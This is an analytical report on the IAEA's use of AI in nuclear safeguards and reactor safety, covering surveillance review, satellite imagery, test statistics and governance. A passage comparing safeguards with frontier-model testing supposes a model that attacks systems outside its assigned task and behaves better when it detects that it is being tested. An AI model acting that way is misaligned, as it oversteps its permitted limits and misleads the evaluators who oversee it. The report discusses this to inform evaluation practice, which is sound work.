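Experts at the agency's January 2025 workshop suggested using retrieval-augmented generation, according to the IAEA. In this method, software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer with references to them. An analyst can check the references, but the answer may still be wrong. Retraining a large model on nuclear documents would take considerable resources, and staff would have to repeat it regularly. For sorting text, the experts thought smaller, more transparent models were worth trying first because they sometimes perform better.

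Outside safeguards, the agency does similar work for the International Nuclear Information System (INIS), its public library of nuclear research. The IAEA counted 4.85 million items there in 2023 and was adding about 100,000 a year. Bales (2025) describes five current uses of AI at INIS. Both INIS and OSIS need technical papers sorted by subject, but an error in OSIS could hide a clue about undeclared work, which is more serious than the time a reader loses to a cataloguing error at INIS.

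### Satellite images

Analysts routinely use commercial satellite images to check the information a state has supplied, plan inspections, monitor activity at known nuclear sites and look for undeclared activity, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei. Automated change detection helps mainly with the last two.

The software aligns at least two images of the same place from different dates and marks the areas that differ. An analyst then works out whether each mark shows a new building, an excavation or snow, and compares any real change with the state's declarations. An unexplained change may lead to an inspection.

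Subtracting one image from another marks every difference, including shadows and the colour of trees. A neural network trained on suitable examples can separate construction from such background changes more reliably, but these examples are scarce because the world has few enrichment or reprocessing plants. Participants in the 2025 workshop advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, so that staff could measure a model's performance under safeguards conditions before relying on it.

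It is unclear how far the IAEA has developed its tools for detecting changes in satellite images. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) listed satellite change detection among the methods the agency's information division was developing. Parada Iturria and colleagues wrote in the same year that AI was already helping to process satellite images. In January 2026 the agency was still seeking support to improve change detection in large volumes of data. Analysts therefore probably have some automated help, but not a mature system that covers all the sites they follow. None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure.

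The agency used about 2,800 satellite images in 2025, or about 54 a week, which is few enough for people to examine without a neural network. AI may be more useful for comparing each new image with many older ones, or for watching more places than analysts can now cover. The supply of images is also growing. According to the IAEA, analysts can now pick images directly from a provider's online catalogue and have access to satellites that return to the same place often. They also use radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. One of the department's highest priorities for outside support in 2026 was processing radar, thermal and other data that do not look like ordinary photographs.

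More images also create more opportunities for deception. Parada Iturria and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate satellite images or use AI to generate false information. A change detector would flag a fake building added to an image just as it would a real one, so the analyst still has to compare the image with inspection results and other sources.

### Particles from environmental samples

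Work with nuclear material leaves microscopic particles on floors, walls and equipment. Inspectors typically collect them by wiping surfaces with a cloth, then send the samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to partner laboratories. The IAEA network included 26 qualified laboratories in 2025.

Laboratory staff measure what a particle contains. For uranium, the most useful measurement is the share of the isotope uranium-235, because enrichment raises it. At a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel, a particle with 4 per cent uranium-235 is expected, but one with 60 per cent would need an explanation.

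Schneeweiss and colleagues describe a program that automatically compares particles from a new sample with a global database of earlier ones. An evaluator can then examine the closest matches and consider what might connect them. A particle may come from undeclared work at the site, or it may have arrived on second-hand equipment from elsewhere. Similarity alone cannot show which, so the evaluator also needs the site's history and the state's explanation.

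The agency was developing this comparison itself in 2024. Schneeweiss and colleagues do not specify in their summary which properties the program compares or how often it finds the right match. In its 2026 list, the department asks for help to improve the sample database. It also asks for better ways to recognise man-made particles from their shape and chemical elements under an electron microscope, and leaves the choice of method to its partners.

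This tool depends the most of all the department's AI tools on data that hardly anyone else has. Inspectors took nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, which is a small number for machine learning, although a single sample can contain many particles. An AI company could supply a better matching program, but it would need nuclear chemists to explain which matches are meaningful.

### Simulated accounting data

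The agency also uses AI to produce artificial nuclear accounts. They are useful because of the way evaluators check a plant that handles material in bulk, such as powder or gas. At such a plant inspectors cannot simply count items, so they compare the amount of material that should be there with the amount measured. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

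A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg should have 550 kg left. If staff measure only 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

Some difference is normal because no measurement is perfect. A difference of 3 kg is unremarkable if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 2 kg, but if the standard deviation is 0.5 kg, the difference is six times the typical error and needs an explanation. Evaluators also compare the operator's figures with the inspectors' own measurements, because an operator could falsify the account to hide a loss. The IAEA routinely evaluates every bulk plant that holds or processes more than one *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium).

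Outside statisticians could help improve these methods, but states' declarations are confidential. According to Schneeweiss and colleagues, the agency therefore uses models to generate realistic accounts and inspection results. It gives this simulated data to outside contributors who develop statistical methods, and also uses it for internal training.

Another advantage of simulated data over real records is that the person who creates it knows whether material is missing. A trainer could remove 5 kg of material from an imaginary plant over several months and see whether students, or a new statistical test, detect the loss. Real records rarely allow this, because evaluators seldom learn for certain that a diversion took place.

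Simulated accounts contain only the errors and tricks that their makers included or that the model picked up from earlier records. A test that works well on them could fail at a real plant where a scale drifts in an unexpected way. Participants in the 2025 workshop advised experimenting with synthetic training data in general, but assessing how well it works in real conditions. The published summary reports that the agency is using the simulated accounts, but does not compare results on simulated and real plants.

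### Surveillance review

#### Why cameras watch nuclear material

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras for evidence that nobody has moved nuclear material. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. Seals protect closed containers, while cameras cover places where people move material, such as storage ponds and loading areas. If a camera fails or somebody blocks its view, inspectors may have to measure the material again. Spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium, is especially difficult to remeasure because it is highly radioactive and sits under water or inside heavy casks.

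The agency's cameras, nearly 1,400 of them in 2025, take pictures at set intervals. A camera that took one every five minutes would produce 288 a day. A site with four such cameras would produce more than 100,000 pictures in three months, nearly all of them showing nothing of interest.

Suppose an operator declares that three casks of spent fuel left the pond during those months. An inspector looks for each movement in the pictures and checks it against the declaration. The inspector must also look for any movement the operator did not declare, which takes much longer because there is no date to start from.

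#### Older detection of changes

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed pictures with a program called the General Advanced Review Software. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, a paper presenting the program's replacement, describes the old program as increasingly hard to maintain and less suited to modern needs.

The older tools run simple checks for black images, missing images and changes in the scene, according to *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection*. A black image may mean that the lights failed or that someone covered the lens. A missing image leaves a gap during which something could have happened.

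A basic scene-change detector compares the brightness of each pixel with its value in the previous picture, adds up the differences within the area that matters, and flags the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. It cannot identify what caused the change, so a passing worker or a flickering lamp may trigger it as easily as a moving cask. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real movement. Inspectors therefore still had to examine large amounts of footage by eye, which was slow and prone to error.

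#### What neural networks add

A convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, learns to recognise casks from training pictures in which people have marked them. It adjusts its internal filters until its output matches those marks as closely as possible. In a new picture, it draws a box around anything that resembles a cask and attaches a score. A worker who walks through the scene changes many pixels but is not detected as a cask.

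Researchers from the IAEA and two US national laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, tested this approach on 475 surveillance pictures (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, 2021). Their network identified and located spent-fuel casks with a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent.

*Precision* is the share of the network's detections that are real casks, and *recall* is the share of real casks that it detects. A stricter cut-off for the score usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all the cut-offs, and researchers take the mean if there are several kinds of object. The figure of 92.9 per cent therefore does not mean that the network found 92.9 per cent of the casks.

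The result was promising, but 475 pictures are too few to estimate how many false alarms an inspector would get from 100,000. The result is also of little use for estimating how many events the network would miss, because a cask usually appears in several pictures as it moves, so the network could miss it in one and still catch the movement.

The same team trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one picture to the next, to identify the movement itself. In early tests it indicated whether a cask was entering or leaving a pool, which a single picture of a cask beside the water cannot show.

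The agency first concentrated on CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, and on the more common light-water reactors. Operators can refuel a CANDU reactor while it is running, which produces a steady flow of spent fuel and many casks to follow. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, describe how the system fits into an inspector's work at these plants:

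1. Cameras send their pictures to the agency over a remote connection.
2. Dedicated servers run the networks as the pictures arrive. Inspectors would otherwise have to wait for the results each time they began a review.
3. The results appear as flagged events in Next Generation Surveillance Review, the new review program. It plays the footage from several cameras in step, so the inspector can follow a cask from one view to another.
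4. The program can fill in a draft report with a list of activities relevant to safeguards.
5. The inspector examines and interprets the events.

The team, by then all IAEA staff, reported that the networks were far more accurate than motion detection in tests. Its summary gives no figure for the difference.

#### Unexpected events

A network trained to recognise casks may miss spent fuel that someone removes secretly in a different container or by a different route, because it has no training examples of either. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports the project partners' early work on this problem, using a network that learns from unlabelled footage and flags unexpected behaviour. For example, the network can predict the next picture and alert the inspector when the real one differs greatly.

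This method can detect events that nobody thought to label, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as a new ladder or a different cleaning schedule. The paper called the results promising and the work exploratory. In 2025 the workshop's experts were still suggesting that the agency explore newer models for detecting unexpected movements, so the problem does not appear to be solved.

#### The European training tool

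*Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* notes that labelled pictures are scarce. Plants also look different, so a model trained at one may not recognise equipment at another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a tool for this problem, Next Generation Model Trainer, with help from the IAEA and from Euratom, whose inspectors check nuclear material in the European Union. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool.

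Inspectors train a small classifier for each camera and each area of interest in its view, rather than one general model. A large vision model, already trained on ordinary pictures, converts the area into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to classify the picture as relevant or not. Only the classifier needs training on footage from the plant.

Two techniques reduce the labelling work. In *active learning*, the software prompts the inspector to label the pictures whose labels would help most, often those for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. In *label propagation*, the software copies a label to similar pictures. The inspector does not need to be a programmer, but someone has to maintain many small models, and moving a camera may require retraining its model.

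The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, a reduction of 98 per cent. Euratom is introducing the tool in installations across the EU. The centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, but it does not explain how it established this or how many cameras the figures cover. The figures come from the tool's developer and concern Euratom's work, so they cannot be treated as IAEA results.

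#### Use by IAEA inspectors

By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised its own image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reported that inspectors spent substantially less time on review, but again gave no figure. It also planned to integrate the European trainer into its review program to complement its own object-detection method.

The technology is now used in real inspections, but it is still a small part of the agency's camera work. In the same twelve months the agency authorised another review package, which it had developed with the European Commission and did not describe as AI, for more than 20 additional facilities. Much of the time saved in surveillance may therefore come from better connections and conventional software.

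### Checking spent fuel under water

The IAEA's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, a set of slides from the agency's technical meeting on AI, lists surveillance and spent fuel verification as the two main safeguards applications of AI. Spent fuel in a pond gives off a faint blue glow called Cherenkov light. Inspectors look at it through a special viewer to check that the fuel is there and that nobody has replaced part of it with a dummy.

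The agency now also has a floating robot that moves across the pond and takes the pictures. It came out of a competition the agency held in 2019. With it, inspectors spend less time beside the pond, receive less radiation and can check areas that are hard to reach. The agency has authorised the robot for inspections, and Australia's support programme has developed computer vision software to help it work more autonomously. The agency describes the software as helping to operate the robot and does not say that it decides whether fuel is missing.

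### State of deployment

The table shows the latest status that the agency and its partners have described for each tool. "In use" means that staff work with the tool, though it may not cover every state or plant.

| Tool | State | Built by | Performance figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSIS collection, tags and ranking | In routine use | The agency | None given |
| Sorting and extraction of scientific text | Some use at the agency; laboratory tools in development | The agency; US national laboratories | None given |
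| Reading of paper declarations | Introduced by mid-2025 | Not stated | None given |
| Offline chatbot | Introduced by mid-2025 for administrative work | Not stated | None given |
| Satellite change detection | In development in 2024, perhaps with some use | The agency | None given |
| Particle comparison | In development in 2024 | The agency | None given |
| Simulated accounts | In use in 2024 | The agency | None given |
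| Cask detection in surveillance pictures | Authorised at seven facilities in Canada, validated for one in Japan | The agency, with Brookhaven and Sandia in the early work | 92.9% mean average precision in a 2021 test |
| Next Generation Model Trainer | Being introduced by Euratom; IAEA integration planned | Joint Research Centre | 700 events reduced to 11, at Euratom |
| Computer vision for the pond robot | Developed by mid-2025 | Australian support programme | None given |

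The agency also buys some of its AI. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei mention commercial products with built-in AI that help protect its information and detect tampering with equipment.

A new IAEA initiative called SGAi is meant to find more uses for AI in safeguards and to set rules for it. A second, SGLake, would bring data from separate systems onto one secure platform. SGLake may have to come first, because a model cannot compare a satellite image with a state's accounts if the two are stored in databases that do not connect. As of January 2026, the IAEA was seeking outside help with both data integration and advanced analysis.

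### Skills an inspector of AI developers would also need

Through this work, the agency has learned to apply models to narrow tasks with specialist data. Staff can translate a broad concern about diversion of nuclear material into a specific check that software can perform, such as whether a cask has left a pond. They can work with few examples and confidential records, and they have compared a new method with the one it replaces.

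An inspector of AI developers would need several of the same skills:

- **Defining what to measure.** A rule against dangerous models is of little use until someone specifies which results in which test would break it. Safeguards staff do this when they decide which movements count as relevant.
- **Preparing test cases with specialists.** Engineers alone cannot judge whether an answer about chemistry or computer intrusion is dangerous, just as they cannot judge the meaning of a uranium particle.
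- **Checking a declaration against other evidence.** Evaluators are used to the possibility that the party supplying the data has left something out. A developer could likewise omit a training run or a poor test result.
- **Handling secrets.** An inspector would see valuable code and models, and would often have to work on a closed network.

The third of these draws more on safeguards practice than on AI. An evaluator could compare a company's records with its electricity bills without experience in training neural networks.

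Other parts of inspecting a frontier model have little in common with using the tools described here. A cask detector has one task, and its users know what a correct answer looks like. A frontier model can write programs, answer questions in many fields and operate other software, so an inspector would have to search for abilities that nobody had listed in advance. The inspector would also need to examine how the developer trained the model and check that the version under test was the one in use. Staff have some experience of a large language model through the agency's chatbot, but as users who want help with office work.

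In its slides, the working group suggests a more modest role for the safeguards department, as a leading client for research on fault-proof AI that other industries could also use. It adds that successful projects need both data science and physics, and that the department has experts but needs to do more to guide such work. A demanding client can learn a lot about how a model fails, but mostly with products it has chosen and tasks it has set. An inspector would have to assess models built for other people's purposes.

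## How the agency tests and governs its own AI

Before the safeguards department relies on a model, it has to decide how much error it can accept, who will check the output and who will be responsible for mistakes. Most of what it has published on these questions is advice from the outside experts it invited to Vienna in January 2025. It has published much less about the rules its own staff follow.

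### What the experts advised in January 2025

The IAEA's summary of the workshop says that AI can neither replace inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people still need to validate its output because models do not distinguish correlation from cause and pick up errors and prejudices from their training data. The summary also notes that large language models sometimes hallucinate, giving plausible answers that are completely wrong, and that people cannot always explain how a model reached its output.

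The first of these problems could easily arise in camera review. If a plant always switches on the same lamp before moving a cask, a model trained on its footage might learn to recognise the lamp rather than the cask. It would do well in tests at that plant but miss a cask moved with the lamp off.

These positions are advice, so an analyst who let a model draft a conclusion the following month would have gone against the experts without necessarily breaking a rule. The summary includes a disclaimer that the views are the participants' own, and two of the department's directors wrote in the introduction that the findings would inform internal policies and guidelines.

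Human validation catches false alarms, but finding what the model failed to flag takes a separate test.

Some of the summary's general remarks about AI now look dated. It says that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" and lists self-correction among abilities that were still emerging. This was already open to dispute in January 2025, when developers were offering models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Whether that counts as reasoning is debatable, but the quoted description is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. The advice to validate outputs holds either way, because a model that works in steps can still get a step wrong.

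The experts recommended starting with a well-defined problem and using a simple model built for it. Such models need less computing power and are easier to test, because a program that only sorts papers into categories can go wrong in fewer ways than one that answers any question. The experts also suggested that the department explore large models that handle both pictures and text, since the department often lacks labelled examples and these models can give useful results with very few.

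### Advice on documents, images and training data

For questions about documents, the experts favoured retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages and a model uses them to write an answer. The summary warns of a general weakness in such systems, which it calls "Knowing When You Don't Know". Suppose an analyst asks when a fuel plant opened its second production line, and no document in the collection mentions a second line. The search may still return the closest passages, and the model may write a confident answer from them. A good test would include questions that the collection cannot answer and count how often the system responds that it has no answer.

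The department could reduce such errors with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. One link might record that a company supplied pumps to a plant, and another that the plant belongs to a research institute. An analyst could then connect the company to the institute even if no single document mentions both. Software can also check generated sentences against the links and flag any claim they don't support. The experts thought graphs would be particularly useful to an organisation like the IAEA because they strengthen small language models. But the links can be wrong, and a graph that merges two scientists with the same name would make the mistake look like an established fact.

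*Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* (Kim, 2024) describes a case that shows why the workshop wanted staff to check synthetic training data in real conditions. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States compiled a dataset called Limbo from real and computer-generated pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Researchers trained models on the computer-generated pictures and tested them on real ones. They stressed that such models could learn features unrelated to the containers.

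Kim adds a political difficulty. Without real pictures from plants in many states, nobody can be sure a model works equally well in all of them. The IAEA's image analysis began in Canada and Japan. If a model missed more at plants that look different, states would in effect receive unequal scrutiny, even though inspectors applied the same procedure everywhere.

The internal benchmarks that the experts recommended for satellite images would be fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Public benchmarks may contain many roads and houses but few enrichment plants. The department could collect pairs of images of nuclear sites where it already knows what changed, including some with snow, shadow and thin cloud, and keep them all out of the training data. Staff could then count the misses and false alarms of each new model or version they considered. Keeping the set secret would prevent suppliers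 from tuning their products to it. But the set would be small, so a few unusual images could change the score considerably.

### Which rules the department has adopted

AI was among the department's priorities before the workshop. The IAEA's *Top Priority Capabilities Update for 2024-2025* (2024) included the ability to use AI on large volumes of safeguards data to set priorities, detect changes and check consistency. In an account of its 2024 work, the IAEA (2025) also reported issuing guidelines for using generative AI, which produces text or images. It is unclear whether these are rules for the agency's staff or advice to member states.

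The workshop was meant to inform an AI strategy and a set of policies. The department has adopted the strategy, at least in outline. Senior managers revised the department's Strategic Plan in autumn 2025 and approved the SGAi initiative, which, according to the IAEA, should ensure responsible use of AI through "policies, procedures and governance". The revised plan includes an objective to govern how the department introduces new technologies such as AI.

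It is unclear whether an AI policy specific to safeguards is now in force. In January 2026 the department was still asking for outside support to govern its data with clear policies and role-based access rights. Improving its staff's understanding of AI was one of the 17 abilities for which it most needed help. The following month, the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) listed "operational oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools" among the topics for the November meeting. These documents suggest that the department was working out its rules in early 2026, although a topic can be on the programme even if rules for it already exist.

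The department describes its Strategic Plan as an internal tool, and an AI policy might well be internal too. An internal policy would be no less useful to staff, but it would be a problem for a state that wanted to know how the agency's models handle the state's data or what happens when a model makes a mistake.

The workshop recommended that a policy include documentation, risk assessment, staff training and quality control for as long as a tool is in use. It also recommended revising the rules as the technology changes, since they can quickly become outdated. The published advice sets no numerical standard, such as a maximum share of relevant pictures that a model may miss. Kim asks who would set such a standard, and suggests that states with and without nuclear weapons negotiate it under a body such as the IAEA.

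### Findings that a state can contest

A state has to be able to contest a finding that rests on a model, so it needs to know what in the data produced the model's result. If the agency asks a state to explain a dated satellite image of an unfamiliar building, the state can produce the plans or invite inspectors inside. It can do very little if it is told only that a model gave the site a score of 0.93 for undeclared activity.

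In *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, Murphy and Barr discuss how the agency could use AI without losing its member states' trust. They work at two US nuclear sites, the Y-12 complex and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They list what may worry states about such systems: false accusations of noncompliance, unjustified bias, and uncertainty about what happens to their data and who is accountable. Several of their requirements would help a state answer an accusation, though they do not propose an appeals procedure.

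Their framework adapts a certification scheme run by the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and has four principles:

- **Transparency** means that people know an AI system is in use, what it is for and how it operates.
- **Accountability** covers records, audits, human intervention and a clear answer to who is responsible.
- **Bias** requires staff to monitor the system for unjustified patterns and correct them.
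- **Privacy** includes protecting states' confidential information until the system is retired.

Each principle has goals, and each goal has requirements that an organisation must meet and the evidence that would prove it has met them. The scheme also identifies factors that help or hinder. For example, clear and consistent operation makes transparency easier, and trade secrets make it harder.

As a concrete example, Murphy and Barr describe a hypothetical system for 2031. It follows vehicles in satellite video, traces their routes back from a site and picks out unusual routes. The stops along those routes trigger searches of public records, social media and scientific papers. A central neural network combines the results with the agency's internal documents and gives recommendations on how likely it is that the state is misusing or diverting material.

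Fifteen people from US Department of Energy organisations discussed this system in an online workshop in September 2022. They found it realistic and rated its likely effect on those concerned as medium on average. They were more worried about the parts that search public records and social media, which could expose personal information, rely on false profiles or confuse people with the same name. They then selected some requirements useful to the IAEA and others that would appeal to member states.

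Some requirements appealed to both the agency and states, for different reasons. By monitoring the system's behaviour, the agency could check that it was working properly and reassure states that nobody was misusing the system or their data. Clear written descriptions would help the agency keep its practice consistent despite high staff turnover. Participants thought the agency already had several of the necessary habits, including human review, quality control and technical training. Many had never considered how to retire an AI system, which matters because an old model may have been trained on confidential data.

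The framework is a useful checklist, but it has had little testing. All 15 participants came from one government's nuclear organisations, so their choices for other states were informed guesses. Murphy and Barr recommend involving international experts and the IAEA, and attaching measurable criteria to the requirements. One participant warned that the framework would be unworkable if applying it became too burdensome.

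The hypothetical system also comes close to drawing safeguards conclusions, which the 2025 experts ruled out. Its recommendation on the likelihood of diversion would not formally be such a conclusion, but an evaluator might find it hard to ignore.

Transparency also carries risks. A full explanation of which routes attract attention would show a state how to avoid it, and some of the data behind a model may belong to other states. The 2022 participants saw this problem and asked how much information the agency should share and with whom. One answer would be to use a model only to show analysts where to look. The analyst would then have to support the finding with evidence that makes sense without the model's score, and would present that evidence to the state. This works well for a flagged journal article or a picture of a cask, but not for the 2031 system if it flags something because of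 a combination of many weak signals that each mean little alone.

### A hypothetical example of screening

Some arithmetic shows why a screening model is hard to test. The figures below are invented, except for the number of cameras, which is close to the agency's total in 2022.

If 1,300 cameras each take one picture every ten minutes, they produce 187,200 pictures a day. At ten seconds each, a person would need 520 hours to review them all. If a model flags 1 per cent for people to examine, reviewing those 1,872 pictures takes 5.2 hours.

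If 40 of the day's frames show a movement that matters and the model misses 5 per cent of such frames, it flags 38 of them. The other 1,834 frames it flags are false alarms, which make up about 98 per cent of what the reviewers see. They would still be much better off with the model, provided they kept paying attention.

The two missed frames may be harmless, because a movement that lasts half an hour appears in three frames and the reviewer needs only one. If the misses are independent, the chance of losing all three is

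0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

But the misses may share a cause. Fog on the lens or a tarpaulin over the cask would affect all three frames. If such a cause accounts for every miss, the model misses the whole event as often as it misses a single frame. The middle row of the table assumes that a shared cause hides 1 per cent of events completely and that the remaining misses are independent.

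| Why the model misses 5% of relevant frames | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 1 in 8,000 |
| A shared cause in 1% of events, independent errors otherwise | About 1 in 100 |
| A shared cause behind every miss | 1 in 20 |

All three models would score the same on a test that counted single frames. To tell them apart, staff would have to test whole events and include conditions that might make a model fail. The 1-in-8,000 figure is least reliable in the most important case, the secret removal of fuel, because someone attempting it would look for those conditions.

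The number of test cases needed is another obstacle. If a model detects all of 59 independently chosen relevant frames, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of frames like them. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 event in 8,000, the tester would need about 24,000 events without a miss. The agency may be able to collect many examples of ordinary cask movements, but it has no comparable stock of secret removals. It would have to stage or simulate them, and the test would then cover only the methods its designers had thought of.

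The department could also set the model to flag more frames. Flagging 2 per cent of them might reduce the misses from 5 per cent to 2, but would add another 5.2 hours of review a day. Kim describes this trade-off as also political, since a false alarm may cast suspicion on a state that has kept its promises, while a miss may leave a weapons programme undetected. A second kind of sensor would help with misses that share a cause. The 2025 experts suggested combining data from several sources, and a radiation detector beside the pond is not affected by fog on a camera lens.

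### How testing a frontier model compares

A second invented example shows how a test of a frontier model would differ. Suppose a government institute examines a new general-purpose model before its release. In each of 200 runs, the testers ask the model to break into one computer on a simulated network. In 10 runs, or 5 per cent, the model also attacks a second computer that was outside the scope of the task.

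The institute would need access that ordinary customers do not have. The developer would have to provide the model before release, and perhaps switch off the filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers about hacking. Tests with the filters off would show how the model behaves without them, but not how often users of the public version would see the same behaviour.

Repeated runs were essential because a frontier model may act differently each time it gets the same task. If a model makes an unrequested attack in 5 per cent of runs, and each run is independent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will show no attack. A tester who stopped after ten runs could easily call the model safe. As in the camera example, a good result in a small test is weak evidence about rare events. In both fields, testers also have to build realistic cases, estimate a failure rate, and allow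 for the possibility that conditions outside the test will be different.

The two tests differ more in what the tester looks for. For a cask detector, staff can mark the right answer on each picture in advance. In the invented frontier test, the harmful action is not part of the task, so a score for completing the task would not reflect it. The testers would need to know enough about hacking to recognise an attack and build targets for it. The IAEA's nuclear specialists could design and judge a test of dangerous nuclear knowledge, but not one of hacking.

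The possible deception is also different. Safeguards staff expect a state to hide material from their model, and they know a lot about how states might try. In a frontier evaluation, the developer may have reasons to hide a fault, and the model, unlike a cask detector, may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. The agency's practice of comparing declarations with independent evidence would help detect deception by the developer, but it offers no obvious way to detect deception by the model.

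The agency also controls its own tests. It can choose the test images, rerun its software and refuse to authorise a tool that fails. An outside institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates or is legally required to give access, and the same would be true of an AI overseer.

The IAEA may need some of these newer methods for its own work. The 2025 experts thought AI agents could be useful for repetitive tasks, but warned that agents can behave unpredictably and that the department would need several layers of protection against unauthorised access and altered data. If the department gave an agent access to its databases, staff would have to not only check its answers but also run the same task many times and examine every file the agent opened or changed, including those the task did not require.

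## AI in nuclear plants and the agency's guidance to regulators

The IAEA's work on nuclear power plants is the closest it comes to setting expectations for AI that others build and run. It advises operators and regulators, publishes reports and coordinates research. But national regulators decide what a plant may install. The regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles on nuclear AI a year before the IAEA published its fullest guidance.

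### Uses, from the archive to the control room

The IAEA's technical report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) covers AI uses with very different consequences. Most of these uses were still in the pilot phase.

The least critical uses involve text. A plant accumulates decades of work orders, inspection reports and manuals, often in separate databases that offer only keyword search. A large language model can find passages by their meaning and summarise them. Staff also record anything out of order in condition reports, which several plants already use AI to sort by severity. A wrong search result usually wastes time, since an engineer can open the original document. An error is more serious if the software rates a dangerous defect as trivial and nobody looks at it again.

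Nuclear plants service much of their equipment on a fixed schedule. With predictive maintenance, a model can learn from temperature, flow and vibration how a healthy machine behaves and estimate when a part will need attention. Operators of boiling water reactors use a related model when they plan fuel loading. It predicts how much moisture the steam will carry towards the turbine, where the moisture can damage components and increase workers' exposure to radiation. Its developers stressed that nuclear datasets tend to be small, so the model also needs physics and expert knowledge.

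Anomaly detection means looking for signs that something is already wrong. Metallic deposits on the mechanisms that move a reactor's control rods can make them drop a rod, which causes downtime. The deposits show up as irregular electric currents, but finding them by hand takes hundreds of hours. Seuaciuc-Osorio, Virkkunen and colleagues report in Nuclear Engineering International that machine learning can detect them with 96 per cent accuracy almost in real time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the deposits are, because if they affected 1 per cent of measurements, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate.

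Researchers trained neural networks to detect faulty sensors in the core cooling system of an Egyptian research reactor, with one network for each signal. Each network estimates what its sensor should read, and a large gap between the estimate and the actual reading marks the sensor as faulty. The system then passes on the estimate in place of the reading. This goes further than raising an alarm, because the monitoring system then relies on an estimate instead of a measurement.

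AI can also advise operators in the control room. Researchers have tested one support system on a full simulator. It detects faults earlier than conventional displays, and a study of the crews who used it gave positive results. Other software groups alarms and guides the operator to the cause, although the operator must still be able to open the complete list of alarms. The most critical use is control, where the model would act by itself. Seuaciuc-Osorio and colleagues suggest that machine learning could run the reactor core to meet several goals at once, such as safety, economy and the needs of the grid.

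In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. The examples in the lower row of the table are theirs, and those in the upper row are added for illustration.

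| | A person decides with help from AI | AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one: searching old work orders | Region two: filing minor condition reports automatically |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region three: helping to design or maintain a safety system | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection |

In region three, people have time to check the output, but an error they miss could be serious. In region four, they may not have time, so either the AI must work properly or a sturdier system must limit the damage if it fails.

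### Why learned models fit badly with safety-grade systems

Instrumentation and control means the sensors, logic and actuators that monitor and run a plant. The safety-grade part must work when other things have failed. It includes the protection system, which can trip the reactor (shut it down rapidly and automatically). A conventional protection channel might compare the coolant pressure with a fixed limit, and the reactor trips if enough channels detect that the pressure has crossed it. Operators can memorize such logic and notice when it malfunctions.

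Engineers expect this equipment to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output within a known time. A neural network can meet that narrow definition if its developers freeze it after training, but not if it keeps learning in service, because its outputs may change and earlier test results may no longer hold. Even a frozen network's output is hard to predict for inputs that nobody has tried.

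Neural networks also make traceability difficult. Developers of conventional safety software link each written requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, so a reviewer can find out why any line of code is there. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Developers can document the data, the training and the tests, but this does not explain why the network produced a particular output.

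Testing cannot fill the gap because there are too many possible combinations of inputs. If a protection system reads ten signals and each can take 100 distinct values, there are 100¹⁰ combinations. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years. Conventional logic has the same number of combinations, but if it compares each signal with its own limit, engineers can check the ten comparisons separately. They usually cannot split up a neural network this way, because any signal may alter the effect of any other.

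The three regulators therefore concluded that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. In 2024 they also knew of no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Safety analysts normally use components' failure probabilities to assess the whole plant. Replacing testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, would also be difficult. The IAEA warns that the complexity of deep learning models may limit their use where a regulator requires such a proof.

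Defence in depth means that a plant has several independent layers of protection, so that no single cause should make them all fail. If a plant ran the same trained model in four redundant channels, all four could misread an unfamiliar situation in the same way. Several plants that shared a model could also have the same fault at once.

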